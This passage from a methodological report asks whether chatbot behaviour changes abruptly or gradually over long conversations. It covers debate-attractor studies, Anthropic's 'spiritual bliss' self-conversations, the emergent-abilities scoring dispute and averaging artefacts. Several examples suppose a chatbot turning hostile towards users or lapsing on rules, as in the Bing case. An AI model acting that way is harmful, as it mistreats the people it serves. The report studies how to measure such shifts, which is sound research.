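One way to test for a change of regime is to check whether a rule that predicts the model's replies before a shift still works after it. Researchers would collect many conversations that shifted and date each shift by some independent sign, such as the model adopting a new name. They would fit a rule to the turns before the shift to predict some feature of the next reply, such as its hostility, then apply it unchanged to the turns after. They would also fit a second rule, no more complicated than the first, to the later turns of some of the conversations and test it on the later turns of the others. If the regime changed, the first rule should fail after the shift and the second should succeed.

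A common score for the rules is their average surprise, −ln(p), where p is the probability the rule gave to what happened. Suppose that friendly messages receive hostile replies 2% of the time before the shift and 90% of the time after it. A rule that still predicts 2% scores about 3.5 after the shift, far worse than the 0.69 from always guessing 50%. A rule that predicts 90% scores about 0.33.

The early rule's failure after a shift counts against the growing-quantity explanation only if the rule lets evidence accumulate over the conversation. A rule that uses only the latest message would also fail after the shift in equation 9, where only the amount of evidence changes.

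A test that fits a rule to early turns also needs enough data. In the earlier example, the log-odds of a hostile reply began at −6 and rose by 1 each turn. A hundred such conversations would contain only about seven hostile replies in their first three turns. A rule fitted to so few could fail on later turns just because its slope was slightly wrong.

Krakauer and colleagues would want more than a successful prediction test before calling a shift emergent. They contrast physical systems, in which simple and nearly identical parts produce complex structure, with systems that absorb structure from a complex environment, such as organisms, economies and language models. Training adjusts each part of a language model individually, so it might produce a behaviour directly, without any compact internal organisation. They think outside behaviour is insufficient evidence of emergence in such systems,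 so for a language model the evidence must also include its activations. The prediction test can establish a change of regime as this report uses the term, which is a weaker claim than emergence.

### Where debates between models end up

The most systematic evidence from dialogue comes from *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in which language models debated each other for 20 turns on each of 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. Each debate paired two copies of the same model or two different models, with one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The main comparison covers seven models. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for ten turns instead of 20 because of the cost.

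Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. When copies of the same model debated each other, their final replies tended to fall in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic.

Ko and Geiping scored how separate these regions were. They divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the model's own spread, the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. They take any score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest rival's. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

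That standard is too easy to meet. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. For a model A with nearest rival B, this gives

score = 1 + (spread of B + d²) / spread of A

where d is the distance between the centres. The score is above 1 as long as B has any spread at all, and two identical sets of endpoints, lying exactly on top of each other, would score 2. Four of the eight models score less than that.

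The published spreads allow a stricter comparison. The squared distance (d²) between the centres of Nemotron and the model nearest to it, Gemini Flash, is about 0.12, while Nemotron's own spread is 0.37. The two centres are therefore closer together than Nemotron's endpoints typically are to their centre. Only Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash have a d² larger than their own spread, and only slightly.

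A more informative check by Ko and Geiping used the silhouette score, which compares how close each endpoint is to its own group and to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066 when they grouped endpoints by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Shuffling the labels at random almost never produced a score as high as the one for models. The endpoints therefore differ somewhat by model, but the models' regions overlap heavily.

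The pattern also held when Ko and Geiping changed the set-up. Models still separated when both debaters had the neutral role of "discussant", so the regions don't depend on adversarial roles. Selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. A different program for converting text into numbers gave broadly the same results.

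Whether these regions are attractors is less certain. If debates were converging on a set of states, replies on different topics should generally become more alike. They did for three models, and for Gemini Flash the spread across topics fell to about 60% of its starting value. The spread grew for the other five models and more than doubled for Claude Opus. By definition, debates should also return to an attractor after being disturbed, but Ko and Geiping did not disturb debates in progress to test this.

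#### New rules or a house style?

Separate endpoints could just reflect each model's usual style. If one model always writes in bold type and another always thanks its partner, their replies will differ throughout the conversation, not only at the end.

The models began the debates in a shared region and moved apart over successive turns. Another language model scored each message for traits such as agreement and rebuttal. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few, while rebuttal became rarer. For Claude Haiku, the share of content that commented on the conversation itself rose from about 7% to 48%. A fixed style cannot explain these changes, but a style that strengthens as the model reads more of it could, and that is a growing quantity. The shift also looks gradual in these averages, although averages can hide abrupt changes in individual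 debates.

Results from debates between different models fit a mixture of influences better than a switch. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, where 0 is no movement and 1 is the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average and Claude Haiku 0.27. At least 98% of each model's endpoints lay between 0 and 1. If each region had its own rules and a debate had to follow one set or the other, the results should cluster near the two ends. However, the endpoints lay well off the straight line between the regions, so this measure captures only part of the movement.

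The best candidate for a change of regime is a debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite. The models began by arguing about the policy, but by the later turns they were exchanging nearly identical messages of thanks and praise. At that point, copying the last message would probably have predicted the next one better than reasoning about uniforms.

This happened in more than one debate. Ko and Geiping measured the overlap in wording between consecutive turns on a scale from 0 to 1. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the overlap rose and then levelled off between about 0.67 and 0.85, but for Grok and Claude it only reached about 0.2. A rule of "repeat the last message" would therefore predict late turns fairly well in some models' debates, which is half of the prediction test. The other half, which Ko and Geiping did not try, would be to show that a rule fitted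 to the early turns fails on the later ones even when it allows for accumulation.

### Spiritual bliss and endless repetition

The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 describes conversations between two copies of Opus 4 given minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or nearly empty messages. One transcript in a set of 200 contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

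Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, and there is some evidence that conversations reach it from different starting points, as the definition requires. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One started with a plan for a hidden criminal network and ended in fragments of Zen Buddhism. But about 87% did not reach the state in that time. When the copies could end their conversations, they usually did so after about seven turns, after thanking each other but before reaching the spiritual stage.

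The system card describes a progression through stages but gives no turn-by-turn measurements, so it can't show how abrupt the entry was. A single rule could also have operated throughout the conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to repeatedly passing an image through an AI art program, which can end in a caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the account, each copy reflects a slightly intensified version of its partner's tendencies. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first.

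According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of a subsequent Anthropic system card, the most common topic was consciousness for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but among later models it was performativity for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. The Haiku result matches Ko and Geiping's, which came from a quite different set-up. Training therefore strongly affects where such conversations go, as the house-style reading would predict. But this doesn't settle whether a conversation follows different rules once it gets there, because models could end up on different topics and still each go through a change of regime.

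Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, studied a much simpler exchange, which allows a cleaner argument. They connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which had not had the later training that produces a chat assistant. The models started from a single sentence and took turns writing up to 50 tokens, for 25 turns of two messages each. In 35 of 50 runs, they fell into repetition. One run opened with a remark about train stations at night and ended with lists of local shops the writer liked to visit. Once a loop began, it tended to last until the end of the run.

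Each model read only the other's latest message, so the context never grew, and evidence from earlier turns couldn't accumulate in it as it does in equation 9. A quantity could have grown only through the messages themselves, if each was slightly more repetitive than the last. That might explain the gradual collapses Maiti and colleagues saw in some runs, but they also saw sudden ones.

A sudden collapse in these dialogues does not require a growing quantity. Every message could have the same small chance of containing a phrase that traps both models. If that chance were about 2.4%, 70% of runs would collapse within 50 messages, the proportion that Maiti and colleagues found. The collapses would also start at widely scattered points, as they did in the experiment. Other mechanisms could produce the same figures, so this shows only that a constant chance is enough to explain them.

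These runs also show how a regime can change while the underlying rules stay fixed. The same two models, with the same settings, generated each message from the one before it throughout. But predicting the early messages requires something close to the models themselves, while the later ones can be predicted by assuming repetition. This is the kind of shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, although they would still want to know what happened inside the models. The runs also differ greatly from the Bing case, since no person took part and the models kept no record beyond the last message.

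### Who decides what is qualitative?

A sceptic can object that "qualitative" describes the observer's vocabulary more than the conversation. Any two rules can be combined into one by adding a condition, such as using the first rule until the model changes its name and the second after that. And a researcher who has the model's weights and the whole context can calculate the probability of every next token by the same procedure before and after the shift, so at that level of detail the regime never changes.

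Researchers can compare descriptions of a model's behavior by how well they predict new conversations and how much information they require. Joining two rules with an "if" makes a longer rule, and the extra length is justified only if it improves the predictions. If a simple rule about accumulated evidence predicts just as well, there is no reason to speak of two regimes. The full calculation from the model's weights predicts best, but it uses billions of numbers, and the claim about regimes concerns short descriptions.

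This still depends partly on the observer, who has to choose what to predict. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the replies of Grok's supporters and opponents became more similar in the numerical representation while their stated positions remained different. One researcher might find that a new rule predicts the wording, and another that the old rule still predicts the positions. Both could be right, so anyone who claims that a conversation changed regime has to say which behaviour changed.

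## Whether the jump comes from scoring or averaging

Plotting a curve of hostile replies requires scoring each reply and then averaging the scores over many conversations. Either step can make gradual change look like a jump, and averaging can also hide a real jump. Researchers have argued about the scoring problem since 2022, mostly when discussing the abilities of larger models. Psychologists noticed the averaging problem in the 1930s, in studies of how animals learn.

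### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 topics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored well above chance. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design or training method was the reason, but a later model of the same broad type beat chance once it was large enough.

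Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the later objection when they warned that a score requiring a long answer to be exactly right can hide steady improvement. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they measured the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, and found it already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

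In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scores. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly with the model's size. If an answer of L tokens counts only when every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 8% to 33% to 77%. The average number of correct digits rises from 3 to 4 to 4.75. Progress on the same answers looks like a breakthrough under the first score but steady under the second.

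Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy jumped on problems with four- or five-digit answers. The jump disappeared when they instead counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. Small tests had also made the jumps look sharper. If p, the chance of getting each digit right, is 0.3, a model gets about one five-digit answer in 400 exactly right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 78% of the time. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

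They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed there appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification, because the grade can flip when the correct option's probability rises from just below the top wrong option's to just above it.

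Critics accepted the calculations but not all of the conclusion. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that, for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the argument doesn't show how to predict which scores will jump or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with continuous scores and single-step predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, so their claim allows for such jumps.

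#### Breaks that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported evidence for Tamkin's side in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and plotted test results against each model's loss on its training text rather than against its size. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were examinations and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

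For the two examinations, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the turning point remained. A second continuous score, the Brier score, was already improving before the threshold, but a model can improve this score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75.

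The curve still bends at the threshold, although performance climbs gradually after it. Steady growth in the log-odds of the right answer doesn't easily explain this bend. When the probability is near zero, as in the early turns of the earlier examples, the log-odds can grow a lot with little visible effect. But when the probability is 25%, adding 1 to the log-odds would raise it to about 48%. So the models' tendency to choose the right option was not improving before the threshold, even if something else was.

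*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings within single training runs. In one test, the model reads a few sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. It writes 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction. OLMo3-32B, an openly available model, scored 81% on this test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on common tests stayed stable.

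Wen and colleagues considered whether their choice of score had created these swings. They still found switching when they subtracted the probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one. The switching is stronger evidence than a single jump would be, because stretching or squeezing a scale can make a steep rise look gentle, but a fall and a recovery would still show.

However, the three measurements were 20 billion tokens apart. A single training step barely changed the model's answers, so each swing probably built up over many steps. The weights also differed at each measurement, whereas they stay fixed during a conversation. The result shows that switching between two ways of answering can still appear under a better scoring method, but it doesn't show that a chatbot switches this way during a conversation.

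A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Twenty replies, one score

The formula p^L applies just as well to conversations. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to follow a rule, such as never giving medical advice, and counts a conversation as compliant only if all 20 replies comply. If each reply complies with the same probability, independently of the others, the results are:

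| Probability that one reply complies | Its log-odds | Probability that all 20 comply | Its log-odds | Average lapses per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.36 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.12 | −2.0 | 2 |

From the top row to the bottom, compliance falls by 9 percentage points for single replies and by 70 for whole conversations. In the bottom row, the model still follows the rule in nine out of ten replies, but a tester who saw only the conversation score might conclude that it had stopped following the rule.

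But the 9-point fall is misleading too, because large changes in odds look small when percentages are close to 100. The odds of a lapse rose elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. On the log-odds scale, the fall is 2.4 for single replies and 3.5 for whole conversations, so the all-or-nothing score exaggerates a change that was already substantial.

Replies in a real conversation are not independent, since earlier ones influence later ones. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence is also wrong for the tokens in an answer. In dialogue, the assumption matters a great deal to the conversation score. If 95% of replies comply on average, the score could be 0.95, with one conversation in twenty breaking the rule throughout and the rest never breaking it, or zero, with exactly one lapse in every conversation.

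A conversation score far above p^20, which is 0.36 here, would mean that lapses cluster in certain conversations. One lapse may make the next more likely, or some users may push harder than others.

A related score measures whether a conversation has contained any lapse so far, so it can never fall. With a constant 5% chance of a lapse per reply, the share of conversations with at least one is 23% after five replies, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Someone reading those figures could easily conclude that the model's behaviour gets worse as the conversation goes on, even though it is the same on every turn.

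#### Choosing a continuous score

All-or-nothing scores are sometimes the right ones. If a chatbot must keep a password secret for 20 turns, keeping it for 19 shouldn't earn 95% of the credit. Wei makes this argument about arithmetic, and it is a good one about what matters to users. It doesn't help explain the mechanism, because leaked passwords can rise steeply whether the chance of a lapse grows steadily or the model's behaviour changes abruptly.

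Log-odds are the natural score for the growing-quantity explanation, but they also have drawbacks. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds about as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 99%, though few users would notice the first. Estimating log-odds for probabilities near 0% or 100% also takes a lot of data. If none of 100 sampled replies is hostile, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity, and a single hostile reply in the next hundred would look like an infinite jump.

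A continuous score can also measure the wrong thing, as the Brier score did for models that were only becoming less confident. In dialogue, a researcher might track the probability of one hostile sentence, which could fall while hostility rises if other insults become more likely. The score needs to be continuous and to measure the behaviour in question, but whether a reply is hostile is often a matter of judgment.

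### When the judges disagree

Kim's 2026 paper *The affective thermodynamic relationship* shows how serious this problem can be. Kim gave language models dilemmas in which values conflict, such as whether to protect someone's privacy when disclosure might prevent harm. Kim studied when responses would "collapse", meaning they would no longer address both sides and would retreat into generic reassurance or contradict themselves. The study covered 60 scenarios and more than 9,000 responses from three model families. The estimated collapse rate followed a regular curve as output randomness increased, and the fitted curve accounted for 93–94% of the variation.

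The judgments behind the curve were much less regular. As Kim explains in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (2026), three trained raters each labelled the same 1,500 responses as collapsed or not. Any two of them agreed about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which compares agreement with what chance would produce, was only 0.04 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is

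kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply that raters who labelled at random, but used each label as often as the three trained raters did, would have agreed about 55% of the time. The trained raters agreed roughly two percentage points more often.

The curve can be regular despite such poor agreement, because averaging over many responses removes much of the random error. Suppose raters flag 60% of truly collapsed responses and 40% of sound ones. If the true rate of collapse rises from 0 to 100%, the rate they report will rise from 40% to 60%. The reported curve is the true curve compressed vertically, so purely random errors of this kind can't create a jump in an average.

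Other kinds of disagreement can make a gradual change look sudden. For example, a rater might tolerate growing hostility up to a personal limit and flag everything beyond it. Majority voting also steepens the curve. If each of three raters independently flags a reply with probability q, the majority flags it with probability 3q² − 2q³. As q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the majority's rate rises from 0.22 to 0.78, so the same change looks about 40% larger. Kim used a rule based on majority votes and adjudication, and published the reliability figures with the data.

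The raters may have held different but reasonable views about what counts as collapse, so Kim doesn't treat their disagreement as mere noise. Such differences still make a shift in a conversation as hard to date as noise would, because one rater might place it at turn 8 and another at turn 14 without either being wrong. A language model used as a judge would label more consistently, but it could be applying the same debatable threshold each time.

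### Sudden changes that average to a gradual one

In eleven hypothetical conversations, a chatbot becomes hostile in a single turn and stays hostile. The change comes at turn 5 in the first conversation, at turn 6 in the second, and so on up to turn 15 in the last. The share of hostile conversations is zero at turn 4, 1 in 11 at turn 5, 6 in 11 at turn 10 and 11 in 11 at turn 15. On a graph, the share rises in a straight line by about 9 percentage points per turn, although each conversation changed abruptly.

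If each conversation jumps once and stays there, the average at each turn is the share of conversations that have already jumped, so the curve's shape depends only on when the jumps happen. The curve is a straight line if the jumps are spread evenly across turns and S-shaped if they cluster around turn 10. The right clustering produces exactly the same curve as steady growth in log-odds. We therefore can't distinguish the two explanations using only the average curve from the thousand conversations imagined at the start.

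The order of replies within each conversation is more informative. At turn 10, about half of the eleven conversations are hostile, and ten of the eleven get the same label on turns 9 and 10. If each reply on those turns had an independent 50% chance of being hostile, the two labels would match only half the time. Labels could match more often than that without a change of regime, because one hostile reply can encourage another.

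#### What learning curves taught psychologists

In studies of learning, averaging over a group hides how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves for neuroscientists, traces this problem to Krechevsky, who argued in the 1930s that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying "the actual individual as an individual". William Estes made the point mathematically in 1956, and Gallistel and colleagues returned to it in 2004 with individual animals' learning curves.

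In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) used 50 simulated learners to show how averaging can hide sudden changes. Each learner performed at about chance (50%) until a randomly chosen moment, then suddenly became almost perfect, but the group average rose gradually over the whole session. When they lined up the learners' results at the moment each reached a set standard, the sudden change reappeared in the average.

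They then used the same method on people who had to discover a rule for sorting images into two categories. In two experiments, accuracy rose from about 55% before participants met the standard to about 96% afterward, and nearly all of the rise came between one block of six trials and the next. Averaging participants' scores from the start of the session would have shown a slow improvement that no participant made.

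But individual curves are not always single jumps. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves of 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. The averages followed a smooth curve of diminishing gains. The individual curves were better described by several such curves joined end to end, often with a brief drop in performance at the joins. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth curve best described the performance of only 14% to 22% of people, depending on the task.

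These results concern people, but they show that a close fit to an average is weak evidence about the individuals. They also allow for a mixture of the two explanations, in which a conversation drifts, jumps and then drifts again.

#### The averages behind equation 9

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to averages over 100 random sequences of examples. Near the crossover point, where the average probability is 0.5, each sequence might give a probability of about 0.5, or half might give nearly 0 and the other half nearly 1. The equation could fit the averages equally well in either case, so a good fit doesn't show whether the log-odds grow steadily within any one sequence.

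A researcher could find out fairly easily by reading the model's probability for each sequence directly instead of sampling an answer. Testing 100 sequences at the crossover would then give 100 probabilities. If most are near 0.5, steady growth holds for individual sequences as well as for the average. If most are near 0 or 1, the content or order of the examples is tipping the model one way or the other, and the average reflects how often it tips each way.

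Averaging can distort the numbers even when every sequence changes gradually. Suppose two sequences have log-odds of −6 and 0, which average to −3. Their probabilities are about 0.002 and 0.5, which average to 0.25, and converting that back gives log-odds of about −1.1. Sequences that cross over at different points produce an average that is less steep than any of them. The γ fitted to the average may then be too low for the individual sequences, and using it to predict a single conversation would give too slow a change.

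### Gradual changes that average to a sudden one

Lining conversations up before averaging them can reveal a jump that the average would otherwise hide, but it can also create one. Suppose a hostility score rises by 0.05 every turn for 20 turns, and random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each conversation's largest step will occur where an unusually low error happens to precede an unusually high one. If a researcher lines the conversations up at their largest steps and averages them, the average will jump by a little under 0.6, more than ten times the true change per turn. Adding more conversations won't remove the jump, because every conversation has a largest step.

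If the jump is an artefact, the score dips just before it, peaks just after it and soon returns to the slow upward trend, whereas a lasting shift would keep the score high. A better safeguard than checking this shape is to use one judge's scores to locate each conversation's largest step and a second judge's scores to measure its size. If the jump is an artefact and the judges' errors are unrelated, the second judge's scores should show a step of only about 0.05.

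Lining up people's results at a fixed standard, as Smith and Ell did, carries a similar risk. They required at least five correct answers out of six in each block, sustained over many blocks. By definition, the block just before the run fell short and every block in the run met the standard. Someone who always has a 75% chance of being right would average 59% in blocks that fell short and 89% in blocks that met the standard, an apparent jump of 30 points with no learning.

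Smith and Ell measured this effect by simulating learners with 676 combinations of ability before and after the change. They found almost no exaggeration for learners who went from about 55% to 96%, because someone with a constant 75% chance would practically never meet the standard for 20 blocks in a row. Dating a conversation's shift to the first three hostile replies in a row would give much less protection against exaggeration. If half the replies were hostile throughout, most conversations of 20 turns would contain such a run, and the reply just before the first one would be polite by definition, unless the run opened the conversation.

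### Two clusters across training runs

Averages have also differed from individual cases in the dispute over emergent abilities. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer numbers well, others failing, and few falling in between.

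As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A rise in the chance of success from 45% to 55% is enough to cause this switch, though it barely changes the average. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a fairly smooth improvement, depending on the random seeds.

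All-or-nothing scoring did not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the right answer. They also found two groups in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting part of its final layers and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. The two groups remained when they measured loss instead, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

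A score near zero on a four-option examination is far below chance. The runs in the lower group were failing to answer in the required format, so this split largely reflected whether a model had learned how to take the test. Knowledge of the subjects varied within the upper group. Here too, the apparent jump depends on which behaviour the score measures.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when in training the successful runs succeed. It used Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied by seed, though it usually came earlier in larger models. All ten runs succeeded at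 each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never succeeded.

The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention patterns. Copying the later patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. Baherwani and colleagues mainly tracked one test question at a time, because success came at slightly different times for different questions. Averaging over questions would have blurred the jumps, just as averaging over learners did.

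The two studies show that a smooth average can hide real clusters, and that repeating a run many times can reveal them. But both are about training, where different seeds produce models with different weights, so they don't show that conversations with a single chatbot form two clusters.

### What two clusters would show in a dialogue

To look for bimodality in dialogue, a researcher could run the same opening a few hundred times, stop each conversation at the turn where half the replies across all runs are hostile, and sample many possible next replies for each one. The share of hostile replies estimates how likely hostility is in that conversation. Sampling only one reply wouldn't work, because a single reply is either hostile or not, so the results would form two clusters however the probabilities were distributed.

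Two clusters of probabilities would show that the average conversation is a poor guide to individual ones, but would not establish a change of regime. The clusters might come from differences in users or topics, with provocative users in one and polite users in the other. Repeating the conversation with the same opening and the same scripted user messages rules out that explanation.

The scale can also create clusters. Suppose the log-odds of a hostile reply vary between conversations along a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3. When the researcher converts them to probabilities, about 46% of conversations fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 11% fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The plot of probabilities has a peak near each end, even though the log-odds have a single peak. This happens whenever the bell curve's standard deviation is above about 1.4. By plotting the log-odds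 as well, the researcher could see that the scale created the clusters, provided there are enough sampled replies to estimate probabilities near 0 and 1.

If conversations with the same opening and user messages still fell into two clusters when measured in log-odds, the clusters would be harder to explain by steady growth alone. They would still be compatible with self-reinforcing growth, in which a single rule governs both clusters.

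A single cluster would not rule out a change of regime either, since every run might pass gradually through the same intermediate stages to the new one.

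## Whether the change sharpens as the system grows

Good scoring and repeated runs can show that a conversation changed within a turn or two, but a smooth curve can also be that steep. To tell a steep curve from a true jump, physicists study larger and larger versions of the same system. The curve keeps getting steeper as the system grows if the change is a phase transition, but eventually stops steepening if it is a crossover. This test is hard to apply to a chatbot, partly because a language model is finite and partly because it isn't obvious what would count as a larger conversation.

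### Why the definition needs an infinite system

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains the definition with the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each point on a grid holds a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to line up. Every arrangement of the spins has a weight, exp(−H/T), where H is the arrangement's energy and T is the temperature. The magnet's bulk properties all follow from the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

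On a finite grid, this sum has a finite number of terms. Each term changes smoothly with temperature and the total is always positive, so its logarithm is smooth too, and no bulk property can jump. Only an infinite sum can produce a jump. As late as 1937, physicists at a meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals could not agree on whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

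Strictly speaking, phase transitions occur only in infinite systems, so even the water boiling in a kettle doesn't undergo one. Kadanoff treats phase transitions as extrapolations from large bodies to infinite ones. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10^25 molecules, so nobody could measure how its behaviour differs from that of an infinite body. A chatbot's reply may have only a few hundred tokens, which is few enough for the difference to matter.

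The same argument applies to a language model that writes outputs of a fixed length. The probability of any particular output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of those comes from the sampling formula, which is smooth at every temperature above zero. Because the vocabulary is finite, so is the number of possible outputs, and the total probability of the hostile ones is a finite sum of smooth functions. It can be extremely steep, but it can't jump. (Some software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, and the probabilities can then jump when a token crosses the cut-off. Such a jump comes from the cut-off, not from any collective behaviour of the tokens.)

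An endless text from a model with a fixed context window has no phase transition either, because its long-run distribution changes smoothly with temperature. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can read at once, and when it is full, the model drops the oldest token to make room for the next. Each window then depends only on the one before it, and the number of possible windows is finite. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved that such a process settles into a single long-run distribution, whatever the prompt.

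However, settling can take a very long time. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. It settled after about 30 steps at T = 2 and 300 at T = 1, but had not settled after a million steps at T = 0.2. A real chatbot could therefore behave as if it had a phase transition at every length anyone will test.

Turns raise a separate problem because they are discrete. A curve plotted against turns always moves in steps, so calling one of those steps a "discontinuity" means nothing without a definition. One solution is to fix the turn and vary something continuous, such as the strength of activation steering. Another is to measure how much of the total change falls within a single turn and check whether that share approaches 100% as the system grows.

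### Comparing systems of different sizes

Researchers compare systems of different sizes using a method called finite-size scaling. Let m be the average state of the parts in one run, such as the average spin in a magnet or the share of hostile replies in a conversation. Researchers repeat the run many times at each size N and each value of the control variable. They first check whether the curve of average m against the control variable gets steeper as N increases.

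The next is the size of the fluctuations between runs, which physicists call the susceptibility:

χ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages over runs. If the N parts vary independently, the variance of their average falls as 1/N, so χ does not depend on N. Near a phase transition, distant parts fluctuate together, and the peak in χ keeps growing as the system grows, usually as a power of N, whereas in a crossover it levels off.

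Differences between users can also make χ grow with conversation length. Suppose that no reply influences any other, but that 20% of replies are hostile in half of the conversations and 40% in the other half because the users differ. Then χ = 0.2 + 0.01N, which is 0.3 for conversations of 10 replies and 10.2 for conversations of 1,000. Scripted user messages rule out this explanation, as in the test for two clusters.

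A third check uses the Binder ratio, which describes the shape of the distribution of m:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

U is 0 for a bell curve centred on zero and 2/3 for two narrow peaks equally far either side of it. As a magnet grows, U approaches 0 at high temperatures and 2/3 at low ones, but at a continuous transition it stays roughly the same at every size, so the curves of U against temperature for different sizes cross at one point. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the lack of a single crossing may indicate a crossover. At an abrupt transition, where two phases coexist, U has a deep minimum.

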